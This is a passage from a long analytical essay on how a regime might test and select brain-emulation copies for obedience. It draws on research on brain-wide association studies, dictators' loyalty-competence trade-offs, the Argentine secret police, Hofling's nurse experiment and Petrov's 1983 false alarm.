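The controllers could try to trick a candidate into revealing a secret plan to oppose them. They might wake a copy and tell it that the regime has fallen and that the new government wants to know whose side it was on. A living suspect who saw through the trick would be on her guard afterward, but the controllers could try again with a fresh copy that didn't remember the first attempt. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, 300 attempts would expose the plan with a probability of 99.8%. But a loyal copy that believed the story might also claim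 to have been a secret opponent, to please its supposed liberators. As with the polygraph, controllers who are afraid of spies would reject many loyal people.

### Values that change and failures that spread

A test also shows only what the copy was like on the day it was tested. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which asks whom to upload first, assumes that an emulation inherits the person's traits and is then shaped by its own experiences. Controllers can't easily prevent these later changes by freezing the simulated connections. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation must capture the way a brain changes over time, and a copy that couldn't change would presumably have trouble remembering new orders.

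Shulman's short-lived copies would have little time to change, but they would lose whatever they had learned. As a partial remedy for longer jobs, he suggests that controllers could let one copy learn what it needs, save its state again and use copies of the new state for short parts of the work. But each new state is a slightly different person and needs its own tests. If a copy trains for a month and 300 copies of the result each spend an hour in a staged situation, the testing takes 300 hours of running time, less than half as much as the training. That seems practical for one situation, but not for hundreds after every month of training. Hanson warns that finding and removing differences in values might in general be quite expensive, particularly when the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions.

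Short lives could also give copies a new motive to refuse. Shulman's copies consent to deletion because they care about the shared cause. A copy that obeys only out of fear and knows it will be deleted that evening can't be threatened with death, although Caplan's threat of pain would still work.

The worst outcome for the controllers would be discovering an error only after filling an army with copies of one person. They could reduce this risk by using several templates. Suppose that after all the tests each template still has a 5% chance of being badly misjudged. An army made from one template then has a 5% chance of failing completely. If five templates each supply a fifth of the army, and the errors are independent, the chance that most of the army fails drops to about 0.1%, but the chance that at least one fifth fails rises to 23%. Most rulers would probably accept a higher risk of partial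 mutiny to reduce the risk of a total one. The errors might not be independent, however. If all five templates recognized that a test protest was staged, for example, the results would mislead the controllers about all of them.

A rebel group that stole a copy of the template could use the same tests against the people who invented them. It could try thousands of speeches on the copy, find the one that most reliably made it change sides, and broadcast that speech to the whole army.

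### Can anyone read obedience from the brain?

Controllers could avoid most of these problems if the scan itself showed who would obey. The closest existing research compares many people's brain scans with their test scores, and its results are discouraging. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three collections of MRI scans from a total of about 50,000 people. Its main analysis compared the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and how activity in different regions rises and falls together, with 41 measures including mental ability, mental health and age.

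Marek and colleagues found that the typical correlation between one brain feature and one measure was 0.01, and the largest that held up in a second group of people was 0.16. Many smaller studies had reported correlations above 0.2, which Marek and colleagues attributed to chance. The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 people, and with so few, the correlation can easily be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. Studies that report only their most striking results will therefore mostly report chance findings. In samples of under 500 people, about 5% of apparent links held up when the analysis was repeated in a second group of the same size.

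Combining many brain features worked better. The best prediction, of knowledge such as vocabulary, correlated at 0.39 with people's actual scores. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that such combined predictions don't always need thousands of people. They argued that Marek's team had exaggerated the problem by judging each formula partly on the people used to create it. When they tested formulas only on people left out of that step, 75 to 500 participants were enough for five of the six measures they tried. To improve such studies, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, recommend scanning each person for longer.

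This dispute is mainly about how many people researchers need to scan, which matters less to someone choosing templates than how strong the link is. The average correlation in Spisak and colleagues' analysis was about 0.2. If a brain measure had a correlation of 0.16 with obedience, choosing the top 1% on that measure would raise the share who follow an order from 65% to about 79%, compared with 91% for the conscientiousness scores from the French telephone survey.

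Attempts to predict personality have gone even worse. Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, tried to predict the Big Five traits of 426 people from MRI scans of their main nerve pathways. They used more than 3,400 combinations of methods and traits, and the great majority of the predictions had a correlation of around zero with the real scores. The same methods predicted mental ability markedly better, so the methods alone don't explain the failure. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, tested 84 people for nine links between brain activity and personality that an earlier study had reported, and found none of them. The earlier study had run so many comparisons that about ten links should have looked real by chance. Jajcay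 and colleagues conclude that any link may be subtler than people thought, not that none exists.

The hospital experiment on shocks produced much larger numbers. Among the volunteers who had both obeyed and refused often enough for a comparison, activity in one region behind the forehead during the decision correlated at 0.65 with how often they refused. However, this measure can't predict how an untested person will behave, because it compares her brain activity when she obeys an order to give a shock with her activity when she refuses one, and researchers can calculate it only after she has done both. Tricoche and colleagues also tested whether the brain's response to one shock affected the next decision and found no significant effect. The officer cadets relied on partly different regions from the civilians when they refused, so a formula developed on students might fail on soldiers.

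A full emulation would contain far more information than any of these scans. Each point in the hospital images covered 27 cubic millimetres, which would hold more than 400,000 neurons at the density of the human brain fragment that researchers have mapped. The scan recorded one averaged number for all of them every 2.2 seconds. An emulation would give the state of each neuron at every moment, but the patterns that mean "I will refuse" would not be labelled. Controllers would have to learn to recognise them by watching copies obey and refuse.

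Controllers could record millions of decisions by copies of one template and look for activity that regularly comes before a refusal. Working with a single person is a great advantage. Marek and colleagues note that studies of changes within a person often find larger effects than comparisons between people. Spisak and colleagues give the example of a formula based on only 20 people that worked well in more than 600 others because it predicted a person's state at the time, not what kind of person she was.

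But a template who never refuses would give controllers no refusals to learn from. The hospital researchers had the same difficulty in their pilot studies. Controllers could give some copies worse and worse orders until the copies refused, but the pattern they found might not appear before other kinds of refusal. To detect hidden plans, they would need examples of copies that had them. They could tell loyal copies to pretend, but this would be like polygraph research, which had to rely mostly on mock crimes. Brain reading would be most useful for monitoring copies while they worked and stopping any copy whose activity looked like the start of a refusal it had shown before.

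### Choosing people who refuse illegitimate orders

A government that feared a coup could use the same tests to find the opposite kind of officer. The testers would order 300 copies to arrest the opposition and another 300 to arrest a murderer on a judge's warrant. They would want every copy in the first group to refuse and every copy in the second to comply. This would rule out docile people, who would obey the first order, as well as people who dislike all authority, who would refuse the second.

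To pass both, an officer needs the will to refuse and the ability to recognise an illegitimate order. Obedience experiments mostly measure the will, because the harm in them is obvious. Among the cadets in the brain scanner, those who refused more often also said they had felt worse about giving shocks and sorrier for the victim (correlations between 0.47 and 0.65). This kind of sympathy would help with an order like the one Tricoche and colleagues cite from the 2020 Brereton Report, which described junior Australian soldiers in Afghanistan being told to execute prisoners as an initiation. It would help less with a polite order to postpone an election, where no victim is visibly suffering. It might also lead an officer to refuse a lawful order to evict a family.

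If illegitimate orders were rare, many of an officer's refusals would be mistaken even if she had excellent judgement. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is illegitimate, and that she refuses 95% of these but also, by mistake, 1% of lawful orders. Out of 100,000 orders, she would rightly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 999. Her commanders would soon ignore her objections, since more than nine in ten would be mistaken. She would do better to pause and ask a court or another independent body to confirm a doubtful order, although this takes time and somebody has to be available to answer.

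Recognising an illegitimate order also takes information, and whoever runs the copies controls what they see. A president could show them a forged court ruling or a false report of an armed uprising. Shulman's short-lived copies would be especially easy to fool. If a president had one member of parliament arrested each day on a plausible charge of corruption, a copy that started fresh every morning would see only one arrest and miss the pattern that an officer who remembered the past week would notice. Copies meant to protect a constitution would therefore need long memories, access to news and law that the government can't edit, and ways to talk to one another and to outsiders, but their values are also most likely to drift under these conditions.

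Copies offer one safeguard that no human police force can match. The opposition, the courts and foreign governments could each take the saved state, stage their own illegitimate orders and see whether the copies refused. Nobody would have to trust the government's test results. But anyone who received the file could also use it to find the lie most likely to make the officer obey, so the testers would probably have to work on guarded machines, with their rivals watching.

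## Does choosing against conscience cost judgment and competence?

Controllers who want to stay in power would rather have copies that carry out any order than officers who answer to the courts, but they might worry that selecting for obedience would weaken competence and judgment. A template chosen for obedience could be less able, or afraid to report bad news. She could also carry out a mistaken order that the controllers would have withdrawn if anyone had questioned it. A template could have one of these faults without the others, since even a brilliant officer may hide a defeat.

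### Why dictators hire mediocre aides

Dictators have a reputation for surrounding themselves with mediocre people. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers an explanation. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator hires a vizier, or chief aide, and an enemy may try to bribe the aide to join a plot. The aide cares only about his own fortunes. A competent aide can tell which plots are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain from treason. It is safer for an incompetent aide to stay loyal, because he can't tell a strong plot from a hopeless one.

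Suppose, using made-up numbers, that three plots in ten would succeed with the aide's help. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to him, joining a failed one costs him 2, and staying loyal is worth 0. An aide whose judgement of plots is right 70% of the time should never join, because when he thinks a plot will succeed, he is right only half the time, and joining is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. When an aide who is right 90% of the time thinks a plot will succeed, it does so 79% of the time, and joining is worth about 0.4. The dictator is safe with any aide who is right less than about 82% of the time. If the dictator is weaker, so that half of all plots would succeed, even the aide who is right 70% of the time will betray him when he thinks a plot will succeed. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak dictators have the most reason to avoid competent people.

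A dictator can't easily solve the problem by promising the aide more money, because he can pay only if he survives. Sonin later summarised the argument in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) and called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has no bribe. In it, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and also decides how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. A skilled subordinate expects the next ruler to need him too, so he has little reason to exert himself when the current one is in danger. Fisher College of Business' *The Price of Loyalty* applies the model to companies and warns that a boss who prizes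 loyalty may drive talented workers away. Able people might likewise refuse to volunteer for a scan because of what the controllers wanted the copies for.

Other theorists doubt that rulers gain much by hiring incompetent people. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a serious foreign threat makes even a strong army more loyal. Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, replies that a greater danger than a coup is that a competent army will stand aside during an uprising, because it will probably survive the change of regime. In his model, such an army fights for the ruler only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

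In Egorov and Sonin's model, an aide stays loyal only as long as it is in her interest, and nobody obeys just because an authority gave an order. Someone who was obedient by character would stay loyal however well she could judge a plot's chances, so the model gives controllers a reason to avoid clever opportunists, but not clever people in general. Controllers could also keep a capable copy ignorant of politics. A dictator can't stop a shrewd minister from noticing that the generals have become restless, but a copy that wakes from the same saved state every morning, with no news and no acquaintances, would have very little information for judging a plot. This would work only for jobs that don't require the copy to understand politics.

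### Who joined the Argentine secret police?

Dictatorships rarely leave complete staff records, so most of the evidence that they employ mediocre people is anecdotal. Argentina under the junta that seized power in 1976 is an exception. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, collected the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the kidnapping, torture and killing of thousands of people.

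Scharpf and Gläßel estimate that an otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated bottom. They attribute the difference to the army's promotion system, which forced out officers who failed to rise. An officer with poor marks was unlikely to get the advanced training he needed for promotion, and civilian employers had little use for him. The secret police gave him a chance to show his commitment. Officers stayed in the battalion for almost three years on average, and many then returned to the regular army.

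This is good evidence that weak officers were more likely to join, but much weaker evidence about how obedient they were. Officers could state a preference for the battalion, but the general staff decided where to send them, so the records don't show how much of the pattern came from weak officers wanting to join and how much from commanders choosing them. Class position also explained very little of who joined (about 2% by a rough measure), and about nine in ten officers at the bottom of the class never did. The marks partly reflected a cadet's disciplinary record as well as ability, so some of the "underachievers" may have been bad at following rules.

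Testimony from Greece is mixed. Scharpf and Gläßel quote an officer of the military police who said the force wanted mediocrities, not clever people. But the jailer Michail Petrou, who served in the same force, listed intelligence among the qualities his officers looked for. The officers may have wanted men clever enough to interrogate a prisoner but not ambitious enough to become rivals.

Scharpf and Gläßel's later book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, adds case studies of other regimes. They summarise it in *The Secret Police Playbook*. Scharpf told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that staff cuts and new recruitment schemes at the FBI and the American immigration agency ICE create the same career pressures. He may be right, but nobody has yet published comparable records for either agency.

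If the explanation is right, controllers would want people with no better prospects. In Argentina that came with low ability, but low ability in itself would gain controllers nothing. Copying could preserve a person's lack of prospects indefinitely. A captain scanned on the day the army passed him over for promotion would wake up every time with the same grievance and the same need to prove himself. Controllers could equally well scan a very able officer whose career had stalled because of a scandal or a quarrel with a general.

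### Armies built to prevent coups

A ruler who fears his own army can damage it in several ways. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that such rulers not only favour loyal officers but also deliberately hold back those who have proved themselves in combat. An officer who wins battles could also organise a conspiracy, and his troops might follow him. These rulers also restrict exercises, make field commanders wait for permission from headquarters, and move officers between posts before they can form strong bonds with their units. Her examples include Iraq under Saddam Hussein and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how such regimes waste their military power.

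Most of these measures would weaken an army even if its officers were very able. A brilliant tank commander who has never been allowed to practise with live ammunition will fight badly, and one who needs the capital's approval for every manoeuvre will fight worse. So a coup-proofed army's defeat doesn't show how much it suffered from promoting less able people. Talmadge also lists the Argentine junta's army among her examples, but Scharpf and Gläßel describe its promotions as largely based on merit, with the best cadets much more likely to become generals. Both accounts could be right if the junta left promotions alone and interfered with command and communication.

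Talmadge's best counterexample is North Vietnam. Its Communist Party interfered in the army at least as much as politicians did in the South, but the North promoted competent officers, trained its troops hard and let commanders in the field make decisions. She thinks it could do so because a strong ruling party had little reason to fear a coup. Political control therefore doesn't have to make an army incompetent. The damage comes from a ruler's fear of his officers, and controllers who had tested a template thoroughly might be less afraid of the copies. They could then train the copies properly and give them real authority. If they still didn't trust the template, they would probably restrict the copies as Saddam Hussein restricted his generals, and lose much of the benefit of the template's ability.

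### Dutiful people are usually good workers

These findings concern political loyalty. Obedience from a sense of duty could instead improve performance, because conscientious people tend to do their jobs well. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (1991), by Murray Barrick and Michael Mount, combined 117 studies and found that conscientiousness predicted good work in every kind of job it covered, from sales to policing, with correlations of around 0.2. *A Century of Research on Conscientiousness at Work* (2019), by Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones, pooled 92 such reviews, covering more than a million people, and found a similar average correlation.

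If conscientiousness and job performance have a correlation of 0.2, about 70% of the most conscientious 1% of workers would do better than the typical worker. This weakens Hanson's claim that docility lowers productivity, at least for controllers who can get obedience from a dutiful person instead of a passive one. In the French game show, conscientiousness was the trait most closely associated with giving every shock. A selector who wanted clerks, guards or drivers could therefore choose dutiful people solely for how well they work and perhaps get some extra obedience too.

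Conscientiousness seems to help less as work gets harder. Wilmot and Ones found that it predicts performance less well in highly complex occupations, though they still found some benefit there. Conscientious people also tend to prefer predictable surroundings and to do best at conventional goals, which suits them better to staffing a checkpoint than to working in an intelligence agency. We can't tell from these studies whether dutiful people are worse at noticing that a conventional goal has become a stupid one, because supervisors mostly rate employees on reaching the goals they were set.

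### Bad news that nobody reports

Even an able, hard-working subordinate is of limited use to a ruler if she tells him only what he wants to hear. Talmadge describes a "shoot the messenger" climate in armies whose rulers fear coups. Officers hesitate to report setbacks, and rulers discourage them from sharing information with one another, because officers who talk to one another could also plan a coup.

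In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, this can get worse over time. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he is overthrown, since his victims want revenge. He then puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, makes worse decisions and has to repress more people. Egorov and Sonin give Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example of a disastrous decision that better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop. Local officials reported enormous harvests while millions of people starved.

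Copies tend to keep silent together, just as they tend to obey or refuse together. If each officer has a 30% chance of reporting a certain failure, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent human officers will report it. With ten copies of one officer in the same situation, the chance may be little more than 30%.

Controllers could also get more honest answers by asking a copy for its opinion, recording the answer and returning the copy to its saved state, so that a critic would never suffer for her candour. They could give copies false reports of a defeat and see which saved states produce copies that pass the news on. These methods address fear, but they would help less with a docile person, who gives way to whoever is in front of her. She will try to work out which answer the questioner hopes for, perhaps without noticing. A dutiful person who believes that accurate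 reports are part of her job would be a better choice.

### Nurses who received an order to give an overdose

A subordinate who passes on all the bad news she hears might still carry out an order she should have questioned. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who didn't know they were taking part. While each nurse was on duty, a man telephoned, introduced himself as a doctor and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The box's label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The pills were harmless, and an observer stopped the nurse before she reached the patient.

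In Hofling's study, 21 of 22 nurses set out to give a drug on an order that broke several rules. Simply Psychology lists four warning signs: the nurse didn't know the caller, he gave the order by telephone, the drug wasn't authorised for the ward, and the dose was double the maximum. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 and got almost the opposite result. According to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a student revision page, only two of their 18 nurses obeyed. The table shows how the two experiments differed.

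| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | A doctor the nurse had never met | A doctor the nurse knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar and not authorised | Valium, which nurses knew well |
| Other nurses | Nobody to consult | Colleagues she could ask |
| Set out to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both groups were small, but chance can't explain the difference, because the true rate of obedience was plausibly no lower than 77% in Hofling's situation and no higher than 35% in Rank and Jacobson's. Which change mattered is less clear. Knowing the doctor should, if anything, make nurses more willing to obey, so the drop probably came from their knowledge of the drug, their chance to consult someone, or both. JoVE, which publishes teaching material on experiments, emphasises the discussion with colleagues. Nursing had also changed in eleven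 years, and nurses in 1977 may have been more willing to challenge a doctor.

If knowledge made the difference, these nurses refused because they were skilled enough to see what the dose would do. A controller who wanted nurses to follow every instruction would have had to take away their training or their colleagues, and their obedience would then have worked against him by killing some patients he wanted to keep alive.

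Hofling's results complicate this explanation, because about half of the nurses who obeyed said they had noticed the dose was too high. They knew enough to detect the problem but went to the patient anyway. JoVE also describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who had defied an inappropriate order took more personal responsibility for what happened than those who had obeyed. Like the rescuers, these nurses already knew how they had behaved and may have adjusted their explanations to fit.

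A nurse who refuses to give an overdose also differs from a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd. She is helping the doctor do what he presumably wants, which is to treat the patient, while the soldier is working against what his officer wants. Controllers would like a template who refuses mistaken orders, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses did, but carries out criminal ones as obediently as Hofling's nurses followed the doctor's order.

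### Petrov's false alarm

Sometimes a person has to decide quickly, with nobody to consult. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He was supposed to pass the warning on to his superiors. Instead he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not picked anything up. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the satellites' sensors.

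Petrov's decision to dismiss the alarm isn't much evidence about his conscience, because his reasons were technical. Nobody had ordered him to launch anything, and his superiors might have recognised the error themselves, though writers often present him as a man who disobeyed orders and saved the world. We also know his name because he turned out to be right. An officer who dismissed a real attack for equally sensible reasons would have been a disaster for his country, and there is no list showing how other officers responded to similar alarms.

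Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. He believed they would have raised the alarm. Nobody can check this, but if he was right, a centre staffed entirely with copies of one of those colleagues would probably have raised the alarm no matter which copy was on duty.

### A person with little conscience or one with a strong sense of duty?

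Someone who wanted to avoid conscientious refusal could look for a person with hardly any conscience. The closest trait psychologists measure is psychopathy, a combination of callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and disregard for rules. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined studies of more than 40,000 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012). After they corrected for imperfect measurement, psychopathy correlated at −0.10 with job performance and 0.07 with misconduct such as theft, sabotage and absence. Narcissism was much more closely related to misconduct, at 0.43.

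These effects are tiny. With a correlation of −0.10, about 39% of the most psychopathic 1% of workers would still do better than the typical worker. The true effect could be larger, since the most disruptive people lose their jobs or go to prison and so never appear in such studies. Still, these results offer little support for the idea that callous people are useless at work.

There is also no evidence that callous people obey. A person who feels no guilt about hurting a prisoner probably feels none about disobeying an officer. He does what he is told as long as it benefits him, as the aide does in Egorov and Sonin's model, and he may switch sides if a rival offers more. In the experiments with shocks and noise, measures of callousness likewise did little to predict who would follow orders. A controller might look for somebody callous but not impulsive, since psychologists treat the two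 traits as partly separate, but he would still have to give that person a reason to obey.

A dutiful person has her own reason to obey. She will do what she has promised when nobody is watching, and she can't easily be bought. But she may take her duty more seriously than the controllers do. Major Hering, for example, lost his career because his oath led him to ask whether a launch order would be lawful. Controllers who want destructive obedience need someone who believes her duty is almost entirely to do what her superiors say.

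Research on loyalty suggests how such a person might behave towards everyone else. In *Blind Loyalty?* (2016), John Angus Hildreth, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman report nine studies in which people had a chance to cheat. Members who felt more loyal to their student fraternity or study group generally cheated less. The researchers' explanation is that pledging loyalty makes people think about ethics. But when the group was in strong competition with others, the more loyal members cheated more.

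If this is right, controllers could get an officer who is honest in quiet times but does terrible things when she thinks her side is under attack. A regime that tells its police every day that enemies surround them would be creating that sense of competition between groups. But nobody ordered the participants to cheat, so the studies measure what people do for a group unprompted. The evidence also needs caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies this. I would not base a template programme, or an objection to one, on these nine studies alone.

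The dutiful person seems more reliable than the callous one for unsupervised work. The callous one might do better at a short, closely watched task that would disgust almost anybody, provided that the controllers delete the copy before someone can win it over with a better offer.

### Forty-four people in eight million

Even if able people tend to be disobedient, controllers who need only one person can look for an exception, as in the earlier example about docility. A country of ten million people has about 8 million adults. If ability and obedience were unrelated, 800 of those adults would be in the top 1% for both. With a correlation of −0.3, the number would fall to about 44, and with −0.5, to about one.

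The controllers would also have to find such a person. Suppose they can measure ability perfectly but can measure obedience only with a questionnaire whose scores have a correlation of 0.34 with it. They take the 80,000 most able candidates and keep the 800 with the highest questionnaire scores. If ability and obedience are unrelated, about one in 15 of the 800 will be in the top 1% of the population for obedience. If ability and obedience have a correlation of −0.3, roughly one in 170 will be, so the group would probably include only four or five such people. The controllers would then have to identify them by further testing, and if the scan is destructive, they could test copies only of people who had already died to be scanned.

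The calculation also assumes that ability and obedience can occur in any combination. If good judgement requires the same mental faculty as refusal, choosing from more candidates won't help, because none of them will have good judgement without the capacity to refuse.

### Can someone judge well and never refuse?

One reason to think conscience and judgment are the same faculty is that a person has to question an order before she can see what is wrong with it. A nurse who thinks "this dose will kill him" is comparing the order with its purpose, while a soldier who thinks "these people have done nothing" is comparing it with a moral standard. It may be hard to suppress moral questioning in somebody while encouraging the practical kind. People who have learned not to ask what an order is for could fail to notice when it is mistaken, as well as when it is criminal.

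Studies of brain damage provide some support. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with injuries low in the middle of the frontal lobes who kept their intelligence but made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs et al., 2007) reports that six patients with such injuries, when given moral dilemmas, were unusually willing to approve of personally harming one person to save several others. The same injury seems to weaken both practical judgement and the reluctance to do harm. However, six patients is a very small sample, and an injury of that size can damage several neighbouring systems that normally work independently.

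History offers many counterexamples, in which capable people took part in atrocities. Eight of the 15 officials at the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where the Nazi state coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. Adolf Eichmann, who took the minutes, was good at solving the practical problems of deportation. A doctorate doesn't guarantee good judgement, and the regime these men served made catastrophic mistakes. But people can clearly solve practical problems well without refusing to take part in murder.

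Hofling's nurses are better evidence, because they show that a person can notice a problem and still obey. About half of those who obeyed had seen that the dose was too high. Many of Milgram's participants also argued with the experimenter, told him that the learner was suffering, and then pressed the next switch. A subordinate who reports the problem and then does as she is told is close to ideal for a controller. Many armies try to teach their officers to do this, by encouraging them to argue before a decision and expecting them to carry it out afterwards.

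Such a person would spare the controllers most of the harm from unreported bad news and much of the harm from mistaken orders. She would fail them when there was no time to ask, or when the superior she warned was too stupid or too proud to listen. In Petrov's position, she would have had to decide for herself what to report. The remaining harm depends on the work. It may be close to nothing for a clerk or a prison guard, but very large for a general who loses contact with headquarters.

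It also isn't clear that anyone can keep objecting for years and always give in. Someone who says every week that the orders are wrong may eventually act on her own opinion, or she may stop forming one because it never makes a difference. Controllers could avoid this by returning her to a saved state before either happened. To test whether a suitable template exists at all, they could give the same copies a series of mistaken orders and a series of cruel ones, and look for a person who objected to nearly all of the mistakes and carried out all of the cruelties. If the copies that caught the most mistakes were always the ones that refused to hurt people, the controllers would have to decide how much incompetence to accept.
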